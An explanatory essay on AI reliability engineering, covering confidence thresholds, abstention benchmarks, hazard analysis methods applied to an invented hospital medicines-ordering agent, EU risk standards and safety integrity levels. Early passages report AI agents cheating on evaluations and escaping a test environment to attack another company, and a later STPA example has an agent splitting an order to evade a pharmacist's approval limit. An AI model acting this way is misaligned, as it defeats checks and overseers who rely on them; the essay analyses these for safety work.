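The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little, but the difference between 1% and 50% is clearly real. The rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios, which presumably offer more opportunities to cheat than a typical working day. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

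The car industry's categories don't fit cheating very well. Nothing has broken, so it isn't a malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262. It seems right to call it an insufficiency of the specification when careless instructions failed to forbid the shortcut. But nobody can forbid every shortcut in advance, and the models in the table behaved very differently in the same scenarios, so the behaviour depends on the model as well as on the wording. Cheating isn't simply a lack of ability either, since getting around a check can take considerable skill. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For a fallback plan, it makes sense to classify by purpose and count cheating as a malfunction, because the other team's file is lost whether or not anything broke.

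### Confidence and false alarms

A fallback starts only when a person or an automatic check detects the problem. A blank camera image is easy to detect automatically. A wrong answer of "no pedestrian" from the vision model is harder to detect because it arrives on time and in the same format as a correct one. If such an error triggers no alarm, it is a *silent failure*.

The simplest way to catch silent failures is a confidence threshold: the system accepts an output only if its confidence score is high enough. Kalai and colleagues show how to choose the threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, declining to answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering is worthwhile on average when

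*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0, which means *p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 90%. A hospital would want a far higher threshold for a drug dose than for directions to the cafeteria.

This only works if the score is accurate, so that outputs scored at 90% are right about nine times out of ten. Kalai and colleagues told four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the penalty for a wrong answer and let them decide when to decline. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four ended up with negative totals, so they would have done better by declining every question.

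The same experiment included an additional check that did not rely on the model's own confidence. The model answered each question twice, and then compared the two answers. If they disagreed, it declined to answer. The test used 4,326 SimpleQA questions, and the published scores make it possible to work out what the check did for Gemini 3 Pro when the questions did not mention a penalty:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
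|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| With the check | 61 | 9 | 30 |

The check removed 19 of the 28 wrong answers (68%), but it also suppressed 10 of the 71 right answers, a false alarm rate of 14%. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the check loses 10 points and saves 19 × *L*, so it is worth using when *L* is greater than 10 ÷ 19, or about 0.53. All four models gave fewer wrong answers with the check, but also fewer right ones. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 per hundred.

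The trade-off between catching errors and rejecting correct outputs gets much worse when errors are rare. Suppose a model is wrong only once in 1,000 outputs, and the check still catches 68% of errors and rejects 14% of correct outputs. In 100,000 outputs, it would catch 68 of the 100 errors but also reject about 14,000 correct outputs, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. A warehouse cart that braked for one good picture in seven would be useless. Its designers could make it brake only after several suspicious pictures in a row, but each additional picture would delay the braking, and a brief failure may never trigger it.

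### Unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores can mislead when an input is as unfamiliar as the cardboard wings, so another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, checks the input instead of the answer. A separate program compares each new picture with the training data, for example by measuring how far it lies from them in the model's internal representation, and raises an alarm if it is too different.

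Heavy snow changes the entire image, so it should be relatively easy to detect. The costume is harder to detect because it changes only a small part of an otherwise ordinary street scene. An unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous, since a car can drive safely past a strange sculpture.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor called FAME that runs alongside the AI component and checks it against mathematically precise specifications. This is meant to let engineers work within ISO 26262 even though they cannot fully verify the AI. The monitor should detect silent failures and put the vehicle into a safe state. Engineers can verify the monitor by conventional means because it is much simpler than the AI. The difficulty is writing the specifications. For example, a rule that a pedestrian cannot vanish between two frames would catch a flickering detection but not a person the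 model never detected.

Researchers test how language models handle unfamiliar inputs by asking about things that don't exist. The desired response is *abstention*, or declining to give a definite answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked to classify 200 invented microbe species and explicitly allowed to answer "NA". The models invented a classification in 33.6% of cases. The best, GPT-5-nano, did so 0.5% of the time, and the worst, a small Llama model, 92% of the time. However, because every species was invented, a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score.

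*PhantomBench* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 33.4% across its six main models when they were asked what an invented concept meant, but only 16.2% when they were asked whether it existed. So models often define a concept that they would identify as nonexistent if asked directly. The models that abstained more often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so part of their apparent caution was a higher rate of false alarms.

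### Do models know when not to answer?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It gave 20 language models questions from 20 datasets, which mixed answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Others lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting the information before the final question in ordinary ones. Another language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

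The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did little better than small ones. Training models to reason step by step greatly improves their mathematics, but it reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two models that were tested against their originals. These models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem.

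The benchmark also covers a form of drift: some questions concern facts that changed after the model was trained, so the answer it learned is out of date. Models that answered more of the ordinary questions in this set correctly tended to abstain less on the outdated ones, which suggests that improving general accuracy will not solve the problem by itself.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models were noticeably better at abstaining when a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) described when to do so, without many more false alarms. They also found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models carry internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. If so, a monitor that reads the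 intermediate steps or the internal signs could catch errors that are not visible in the final answer.

The models tested in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are several generations old, and newer ones may do considerably better. Even in the microbe test, GPT-5 recognised 97.5% of the invented names. But the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe remains as long as developers choose models by accuracy.

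None of these methods helps much against cheating, because an agent that has tricked its checker can be rightly confident that it will pass, and the task may be entirely familiar. Finding cheating requires looking at what the agent did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards institute, searched records of past tests with an automated tool and had people confirm the cases it found, but warns that the tool may have missed others. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can tell with certainty when an agent takes one, but an agent that finds a different shortcut can still go unnoticed.

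## Hazard analysis: finding out in advance how a system could cause harm

A fallback can only respond to problems that someone anticipated. *Hazard analysis* is a systematic search for such problems before a system goes into use. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, name four common methods: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts, with FMEA starting from a part that might break, fault tree analysis from an accident, HAZOP from a deviation from the plan, and STPA from a command that might be unsafe.

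Take an AI agent that reorders medicines for a hospital. Every night it reads the pharmacy's stock records, forecasts how much of each medicine the wards will use, and places orders with suppliers online. A pharmacist looks over the stock screen each morning and has to approve any order above €5,000. The hospital uses about 40 vials of the antibiotic vancomycin a day, and a delivery normally takes two days. (The hospital and its figures are invented.)

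### FMEA: from a part to its effects

In an FMEA, a team lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and writes down how each one could fail, why, and what would happen next. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe its effects are, how probable it is and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number*, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Part of the result for the medicines agent might be:

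| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Probability | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock records | A scanner stops recording vials that leave the pharmacy | The agent counts vials that are gone and orders too late | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| Forecast | The model misses a rise in infections | The order is too small | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Link to the supplier | The supplier changes its product codes | Vials of double strength arrive | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
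| Approval message | The message does not reach the pharmacist | A large order waits for days | 6 | 4 | 3 | 72 |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts this method to AI. It covers failures in data and models, in tools, such as timeouts and changed interfaces, and in organisations, such as unclear rules about whom to alert. An agent can also fail in its planning and its actions.

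The last two rows of the table have the same priority, although one failure could lead to an overdose and the other delays a delivery. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why multiplying the scores is flawed. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody knows by how much, and the product of three ranks has no clear meaning. The number 72 can come from 24 different combinations of scores. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 to the priority if the other two scores are both 8, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 if the other scores are 3 and 8.

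Shebl and colleagues also checked whether FMEA teams find the failures that really occur. Two teams at large English teaching hospitals, with 14 members in total, analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. Twenty-two incidents are not many, and staff don't report everything that goes wrong, but the comparison shows that professionals can overlook even an obvious failure.

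### Fault trees: from an accident back to its causes

A fault tree starts at the other end, with an accident. The analyst works backwards to the events that could cause it and records whether each step needs all of those events or just one. For the accident "a patient needs vancomycin and there is none", the tree might look like this:

- The patient goes without if both of these happen:
  - The pharmacy runs out, which takes either of these:
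    - The agent orders too little and the pharmacist does not notice.
    - The supplier delivers late.
  - No nearby hospital can lend any vials.

Engineers look for the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident. This tree has two. In the first, the supplier is late and nobody can lend vials. In the second, the agent orders too little, the pharmacist misses the error, and nobody can lend vials.

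If the events are independent, their probabilities can be combined. Suppose that in any month the agent has a 5% chance of ordering too little, the pharmacist has a 20% chance of missing this, the supplier has a 1% chance of delivering late, and there is a 10% chance that no other hospital can help. The probability of the accident is then about

(0.05 × 0.2 + 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.002 per month

or once in 42 years. But suppose the agent orders too little because the stock records are wrong, and the pharmacist's screen shows the same records. The pharmacist then has no chance of noticing, and the result changes to

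(0.05 + 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.006 per month

or once in 14 years. The FMEA table includes the wrong stock count, but because it takes one failure at a time, it does not show that this failure also disables the pharmacist's check.

A fault tree only covers an accident that somebody has already identified. Its figures can also seem more precise than they are. A supplier's record of late deliveries is a reasonable basis for an estimate, but the 5% for the agent is little more than a guess until the hospital has used the agent for some time, and an update to the model could change that figure overnight.

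### HAZOP: guide words

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a design step by step and applies a fixed list of guide words, such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *early*, *late* and *other than*, to each step. For the agent's order for 400 vials, *more* could prompt someone to think of an order for 4,000, and *other than* could prompt them to think of an order for the wrong strength. The guide words are meant to make people consider possibilities they would otherwise skip. A team that applied *no* to the step "nurse gives dose" would probably have thought of omitted doses.

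Researchers have changed the list to suit AI. *EHAZOP* (2024) applies it to an assistive robot and looks for cases where the robot's behaviour differs from what its user expects, for example by acting earlier or with less autonomy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a 90-minute session in which people who make safety decisions about advanced AI apply words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed", without automated help, to find objections that nobody has recorded yet. In another proposed exercise, they look for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis. This exercise is a good idea because its right answer is known, whereas in an ordinary hazard analysis nobody knows how many hazards are left to find.

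### STPA: unsafe commands

FMEA dates back to the 1940s and fault trees to the early 1960s. Both treat an accident as a chain of failures and human errors. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, explain that engineers found this inadequate as systems became more complex and included more software. In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a matter of control, with people, organisations and machines all keeping each other within safe limits. She and John Thomas later developed STPA from this idea. It has four steps:

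1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent, such as harm to a patient, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard here is a stock too low to last until the next delivery.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback returns. The hospital's managers set rules for the pharmacist, the pharmacist sets limits for the agent, and the agent sends orders to suppliers. Stock counts and delivery notices come back.
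3. They check four ways in which each command could be unsafe: it is missing, it is given when it should not be, it comes too early or too late, or it lasts too long or too short a time.
4. They work out why each unsafe command could occur and write safety requirements to prevent it.

For the command "order vancomycin", the third and fourth steps might produce:

| Case | Unsafe command | Possible reason |
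|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent orders nothing, although the stock will run out before the next delivery | It still counts an order that the supplier has cancelled |
| Wrongly given | The agent orders a product that the manufacturer has recalled | Recall notices go only to the pharmacist |
| Mistimed | The agent orders on Friday evening, and the vials arrive on Tuesday | Nobody told it about the supplier's weekend cut-off |
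| Too long or too short | A daily standing order continues for weeks after an outbreak, or ends before the outbreak does | The forecast reacts slowly to a change in demand |

The last case applies only to commands that continue over time. A single order has no duration, but a standing order does.

STPA is most useful when nothing has broken. Suppose the hospital has instructed the agent to avoid delays, and approval usually takes a day. The agent needs €12,000 worth of medicines, so it places three orders of €4,000 each, none of which needs approval. The stock records are right, the approval system works and the supplier delivers. An FMEA team could easily overlook this because no part has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI in general, that an unsafe command and a loss can result even when every component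 operates properly. Analysts who examine the link between the pharmacist and the agent would see that the limit applies to each order separately. They could require it to apply to a whole week's orders from one supplier. But the pharmacist would then have more orders to approve, and might start approving them without reading them.

STPA does not provide probabilities, since, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains, it does not focus on how likely a risk is. A hospital that has listed forty unsafe commands but has money to prevent only ten needs another way to choose. It could use STPA to find the scenarios and a fault tree to estimate how likely the worst-looking ones are.

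### The sequence in the draft European standard

The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, describes a process that has room for any of these methods. According to the text in iTeh's catalogue, other standards or regulations can require specific methods for a particular system. Before the analysis, the provider has to set criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then goes through the following steps, shown here for the medicines agent:

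1. *Intended purpose.* The provider states what the system is for and under which conditions, for example reordering routine medicines for adult wards.
2. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse.* This can be intentional or accidental. Nurses might exaggerate their ward's needs so that it never runs short.
3. *Characteristics related to risk.* *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that for an agent, these include its level of autonomy, so the provider has to consider which actions need a person and which do not.
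4. *Hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations.* The four methods would mostly be useful here.
5. *Estimation.* The provider estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
6. *Evaluation.* It compares each risk with its criteria.
7. *Control.* It reduces risks that are too high, using a ranked list of measures.
8. *Residual risk.* It checks what remains of each risk, and then the overall residual risk of the system.

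*Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from VDE, a German technology association that also sells consulting on the subject, describes how controls are ranked. Inherently safe design comes first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. An inherently safe design for the medicines agent might give it no way to cancel an order. A protective measure would be a separate alarm that sounds when fewer than 80 vials are left. A warning in the manual comes last because it only works if a busy pharmacist remembers it. If the overall risk remaining after these controls is unacceptable, the provider is not allowed to sell the system.

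The process continues after the sale. The provider collects information about the system in use, which should help it notice drift, and acts on that information.

Much of this process comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The draft has nearly the same steps in the same order, ranks controls the same way, and takes its definition of a "risk management file", the set of records that the process produces, directly from ISO 14971. The draft's main addition is fundamental rights, and it also has a separate clause on testing. ISO 14971 includes a step in which manufacturers can weigh a device's medical benefits against a residual risk that exceeds their criteria, but the draft has no clause with the same title as that step.

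Both documents require objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying an acceptable level. Suppose one provider of a medicines agent decides that a patient may go without vancomycin at most once in 10 years, and a competitor chooses once in 20 years. A system that fails once in 14 years would meet the first provider's criterion but not the second's. The draft limits this freedom somewhat because it defines acceptable risk by the current values of society. Providers also have to take the state of the art into account, so a criterion of once a month would be hard to defend.

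A single level for all AI would not make sense either, since the draft has to cover everything from hiring tools to border control. But the lack of a number matters more for AI than for medical devices. An independent body examines most riskier medical devices before they go on sale, whereas the AI Act lets providers assess their own conformity for most of the uses in its Annex III. These providers both choose the criteria and decide whether they have met them. Some older industries set numerical targets, which the next section covers.

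### Article 9 and the NIST framework

Article 9 of the AI Act, which sets the legal duty behind the draft, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It also requires that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

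The EU AI Act does not define "acceptable" residual risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into a list of questions for providers, including how they define it. The Act also provides no method of calculation, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found none in related documents, from the original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines.

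VDE's claim that Article 9, unlike the draft, does not rank the measures for reducing risk seems too strong. Paragraph 5 lists elimination or reduction of risks through design, then control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, then information and training. The draft has the same order, and the second item makes sense only if the provider has already tried the first.

The medicines agent may be exempt from all of these duties. Annex III does not mention stock control in hospitals, and software that only orders supplies would probably not count as a medical device. Any hazard analysis by the provider would then be voluntary.

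The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary. Its four functions are *govern* (assign responsibilities), *map* (describe the system, its setting and what could go wrong), *measure* (test and track the risks) and *manage* (decide which risks to treat and how). A hazard analysis would mostly fall under *map*. Like many international AI standards, the framework also covers risks to the organisation that uses the AI. Like the European draft, it sets no acceptable level of risk. Development and deployment should stop safely if a system presents unacceptable risks, but the organisation decides which risks are unacceptable.

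*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) finds the NIST framework and similar guidelines too abstract to put into practice easily. Its lead authors, who work at Siemens, instead offer a ready-made list of "AI hazards", such as biased training data and a poor choice of model. Each entry records when in the system's life the hazard arises, what kind of method can treat it, and whether it concerns the software or its whole setting. The paper uses "hazard" for the root cause of a problem, which most safety standards would call a fault or a cause. A list like this is quick to use and helps teams new to the subject. However, it would not contain the supplier's weekend cut-off or the €5,000 approval limit, because these exist only in one hospital.

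### Trials on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tested STPA on three real AI systems: a Dutch warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Their sources differed for each system, ranging from one meeting and a published article for the sepsis system to eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the image generators. The lead author carried out the analyses and drew nine control diagrams.

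The four steps worked on all three systems, and the third step, finding unsafe commands, needed the least change. The researchers found that the same AI can either advise people or command them, depending on how it is used. The sepsis system is meant to advise doctors, but it effectively commands them if the hospital requires them to act on its warnings. A doctor who misunderstands a warning could also make the wrong diagnosis even if an audit of the model's accuracy found no problems. The researchers also found a type of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do and its safeguards no longer fit.

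The lead author checked the hazards against published research and with experts. This can show that the hazards are plausible, but not that the list is complete, which is the problem Shebl and colleagues found in the hospitals they studied. Other analysts might also have drawn different diagrams. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend that several people do the analysis and compare their lists.

In an earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) compared FMEA and STPA by applying both to image generators at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and use by artists. They deliberately did not adapt the methods to social and ethical risks, but found such risks with both. The six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours each. This seems a manageable amount of work for a company, although it excludes the interviews and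 workshops that provided the information.

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, an early model for writing software. They measured what Codex could do before they looked for hazards, because a traditional analysis assumes that engineers know what their system can do, and for a language model they often don't. They found, for example, that Codex could handle two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more.

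They then gave each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They widened the usual severity categories to include discrimination and manipulation. They rated biased code 2B, which they class as unacceptable. Controls such as usage rules and blocked outputs lowered the rating to 2C, which senior managers may accept or reject.

The risk that Codex would help someone build a weapons system was graded 1E, which is acceptable after a review by management. It received an E because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Coding models have since gone far beyond that, and if the E became a C, the hazard would be unacceptable and the company would have to stop operations at once. Khlaaf and colleagues were aware of this and called for continuous evaluation of the model's abilities. Their table also shows how subjective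 such grades are. Limits on how fast people can use Codex and on the kind of code it can generate change the weapons hazard from 1E to 3E. This lowers the severity grade, although one would expect such limits to reduce the likelihood instead.

More recent work applies STPA to the risk of people losing control of an advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns hazards into requirements by inverting them. If the hazard is that a model's abilities exceed its safeguards, one requirement is that the safeguards match those abilities at all times. Another is that the system detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Both requirements are hard to meet because they depend on knowing what the model can do at any given moment.

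Companies can also use AI to carry out the analysis, which creates hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool built around a language model. The researchers applied STPA to the tool itself and found hazards including unlogged requests to the model, reports emailed with unresolved errors, and tampered descriptions that could steer the analysis. Because an incomplete list of hazards looks much like a complete one, a person relying on such a tool might not notice that a hazard is missing.

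Formal hazard analysis is mostly limited to regulated industries, according to people interviewed by Martelaro and colleagues, who approached 37 people and spoke to the eight who agreed, including a safety lead at a driverless car company. Interviewees said that teams elsewhere lacked time and incentives, and that some organisations preferred not to look for hazards because this could make them culpable. One had tried a new method at a company that liked it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common these attitudes are, and the people who declined may have had worse to report. Once it applies, Article 9 should at least change the incentives for providers of high-risk systems.

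### Can a scale measure harm to rights?

Probability and severity scales come from industries where harm means injury or damage. The Carnegie Endowment considers it difficult to write precise standards for non-physical harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to certify respect for fundamental rights.

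The medicines agent might speed up a special order by sending the supplier the name of a patient with HIV. If an employee there deletes the message and nothing else happens, the incident would get the lowest grade on a scale of consequences. It would still be harm under the draft standard, because an interference with a right "does not require any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". The draft also defines severity as a measure of possible consequences, without requiring a number. To reconcile the two definitions, the provider has to treat the loss of privacy as a consequence in itself and decide how serious it is, but the definitions include no method for deciding this.

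Probabilities can mislead too, because an average doesn't show who suffers the harm. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000, and all of those wrongly rejected belong to an ethnic group that makes up 2% of applicants, the tool wrongly rejects one in 20 members of that group, even though its overall error rate may look acceptable. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore considered the distribution of a harm alongside its probability and severity, a sensible addition that any provider could adopt.

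The deeper problem is defining "acceptable". People accept a small risk of injury from cars because cars are useful, but some rights cannot be traded for usefulness in this way. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, from qualified rights, such as privacy, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. Annex C covers how the protection of rights varies and how to set criteria for acceptable interference.

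Under these definitions, a provider could not accept an interference with an absolute right just because it is rare. For a qualified right, European courts generally ask whether an interference has a legal basis, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Probability matters little in this test. For example, it may be lawful for a hospital to record every patient's prescriptions, even though this always interferes with privacy, but a single disclosure to a supplier can be unlawful.

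The objection is therefore right about a single scale but not about hazard analysis as a whole, because analysts can search for harms to rights without scoring them. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon listed loss of patients' privacy alongside loss of life and traced both to their causes in the same way. Probabilities are still useful for deciding which problems to investigate first. The draft's distinction between kinds of rights is a better starting point than a score for deciding what is acceptable, but it requires legal judgement that engineers rarely have. Annex C is also only informative, so a provider does not have to follow it.

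Many providers will need help with hazard analysis. In a December 2025 study based on interviews with providers, users and experts, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, or how to reduce them.

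## Safety integrity levels: how rarely a system may fail dangerously

Under the draft European standard on AI risk management, each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. Several older industries use fixed numerical scales instead. The best-known scale comes from IEC 61508, a seven-part standard for safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable components. Its current edition dates from 2010, and the railway, machinery and process industries have based their own standards on it.

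### From a risk to a level

IEC 61508 is about *safety functions*, which bring a machine into a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. One example is the warehouse cart braking for people. Each safety function has a required *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4, which depends on how much the function must reduce the risk.

Suppose the company with 1,000 carts, each running 5,000 hours a year, will tolerate one broken leg in 20 years. This is one in 100 million cart hours. As before, somebody is in a cart's path 1% of the time, and half of those people cannot jump clear. The braking function may then fail at most

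10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour

or once in 500,000 hours. To find the level, the company looks this figure up in a table:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent use) | Chance of failing when needed (functions needed at most once a year) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% |
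| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The cart needs a SIL 1 braking function. In a busier warehouse, with someone in the path 10% of the time, the limit would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and it would need SIL 2. The brake from the earlier example failed once in 10,000 hours, which is too often even for SIL 1.

Only dangerous failures count, so a cart that brakes for no reason is a nuisance but is not included. The right-hand column is for functions that are rarely needed, such as the pressure-sensitive bumper that triggers a second brake. The bumper is rarely needed because the main brake of any one cart fails only about once in two years. It prevented nine out of ten injuries, so it fails 10% of the time it is needed and just misses SIL 1.

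Engineers can use failure records for relays and sensors to estimate how often hardware fails. They have no such records for new software, whose faults are systematic. IEC 61508-3, the part on software, therefore lists development techniques and grades each one for each level, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". The idea is that stricter methods leave fewer faults. This is plausible, but it is hard to show that a given set of methods leads to a given failure rate.

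### One in a billion flight hours

In aviation, the target depends on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. For large aircraft, a failure condition that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as no more than about once per billion flight hours. It must also not result from any single failure, however improbable.

The reasoning behind this figure is fairly rough. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

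10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target therefore applies separately to each failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is at the strict end of SIL 4.

Each class of consequence also has a *development assurance level*, which determines how thoroughly the developers have to work. For software, the levels come with a number of objectives from the standard DO-178C:

| Consequence | Target per flight hour | Assurance level | Software objectives |
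|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 |

The two middle columns are less closely connected than they appear in the table. Meeting all 71 DO-178C objectives does not justify assigning the software a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Aviation engineers calculate failure rates for hardware and rely on good development practice for software, an approach similar to that of IEC 61508.

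### How long it takes to prove a rate

If nobody can calculate a system's failure rate, the obvious alternative is to run the system and count the failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). If the rate is high, a long run without failures would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of such luck falls to 5%:

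e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ *T* ≈ 3 ÷ *T*

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10 million hours, which is the upper limit for SIL 3, a company therefore needs 30 million hours without a failure. With 1,000 units running day and night, this takes about 3.4 years. The other levels follow in the same way:

| To show a rate below | Upper limit of | Failure-free hours | With 1,000 units running constantly |
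|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | SIL 2 | 3 million | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | Aviation's catastrophic target | 3 billion | 342 years |

One failure during the run raises the bound from 3 ÷ *T* to about 4.7 ÷ *T*, so the company would need 47 million hours in total for SIL 3.

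IEC 61508 accepts operating experience as evidence under the name "proven in use", and IEC has rewritten the annex on it for the next edition, with new explanations and examples. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland conclude that AI systems can't easily accumulate enough failure-free hours in practice. They give the required number as 300 million hours for SIL 4, which matches the table, and 3 million for SIL 1, which is ten times what the formula gives and may be a mistake.

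The company also needs to notice every dangerous failure during those hours, which is difficult when a failure has no visible effect. If a cart fails to detect a worker who steps aside anyway, the failure may go unrecorded, and the hour would then count as failure-free.

More importantly, the evidence applies only to one version of the system in one kind of environment. The count can continue after a technician replaces a worn relay with another of the same type, but strictly it should restart at zero after developers retrain the vision model, because the new model may miss people the old one recognised. The same applies to installing a new camera or moving the system from a bright warehouse to a dim cold store. A company can argue that a small change leaves most of the evidence valid, but it is hard to show that a change to a learned model is small.

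If the developers update the model every month, a thousand carts running constantly collect 720,000 hours between updates, which supports a bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is enough for SIL 1 but never for SIL 2. Reaching SIL 3 within a month would take nearly 42,000 carts. Simulation can add hours much more cheaply, but those hours count only to the extent that the simulated warehouse resembles the real one.

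### What IEC 61508 says about AI

Many people believe IEC 61508 bans AI from all but the least demanding safety functions. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, write that the standard "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, citing a table in Part 3 that marks AI as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards.

The entry covers only how a control system reacts to its own faults. Braband and Schäbe quote it as "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", and the row below it, on dynamic reconfiguration, also concerns reactions to faults. Suppose the cart's speed sensor fails, and an AI program in the brake controller works out a new way to estimate speed while the cart is moving. Nobody could predict what the controller would do next. By contrast, a vision model that recognises people does its ordinary job whether or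 not anything has broken. Braband and Schäbe argue that this kind of AI is a feature of the system, so the entry does not apply to it.

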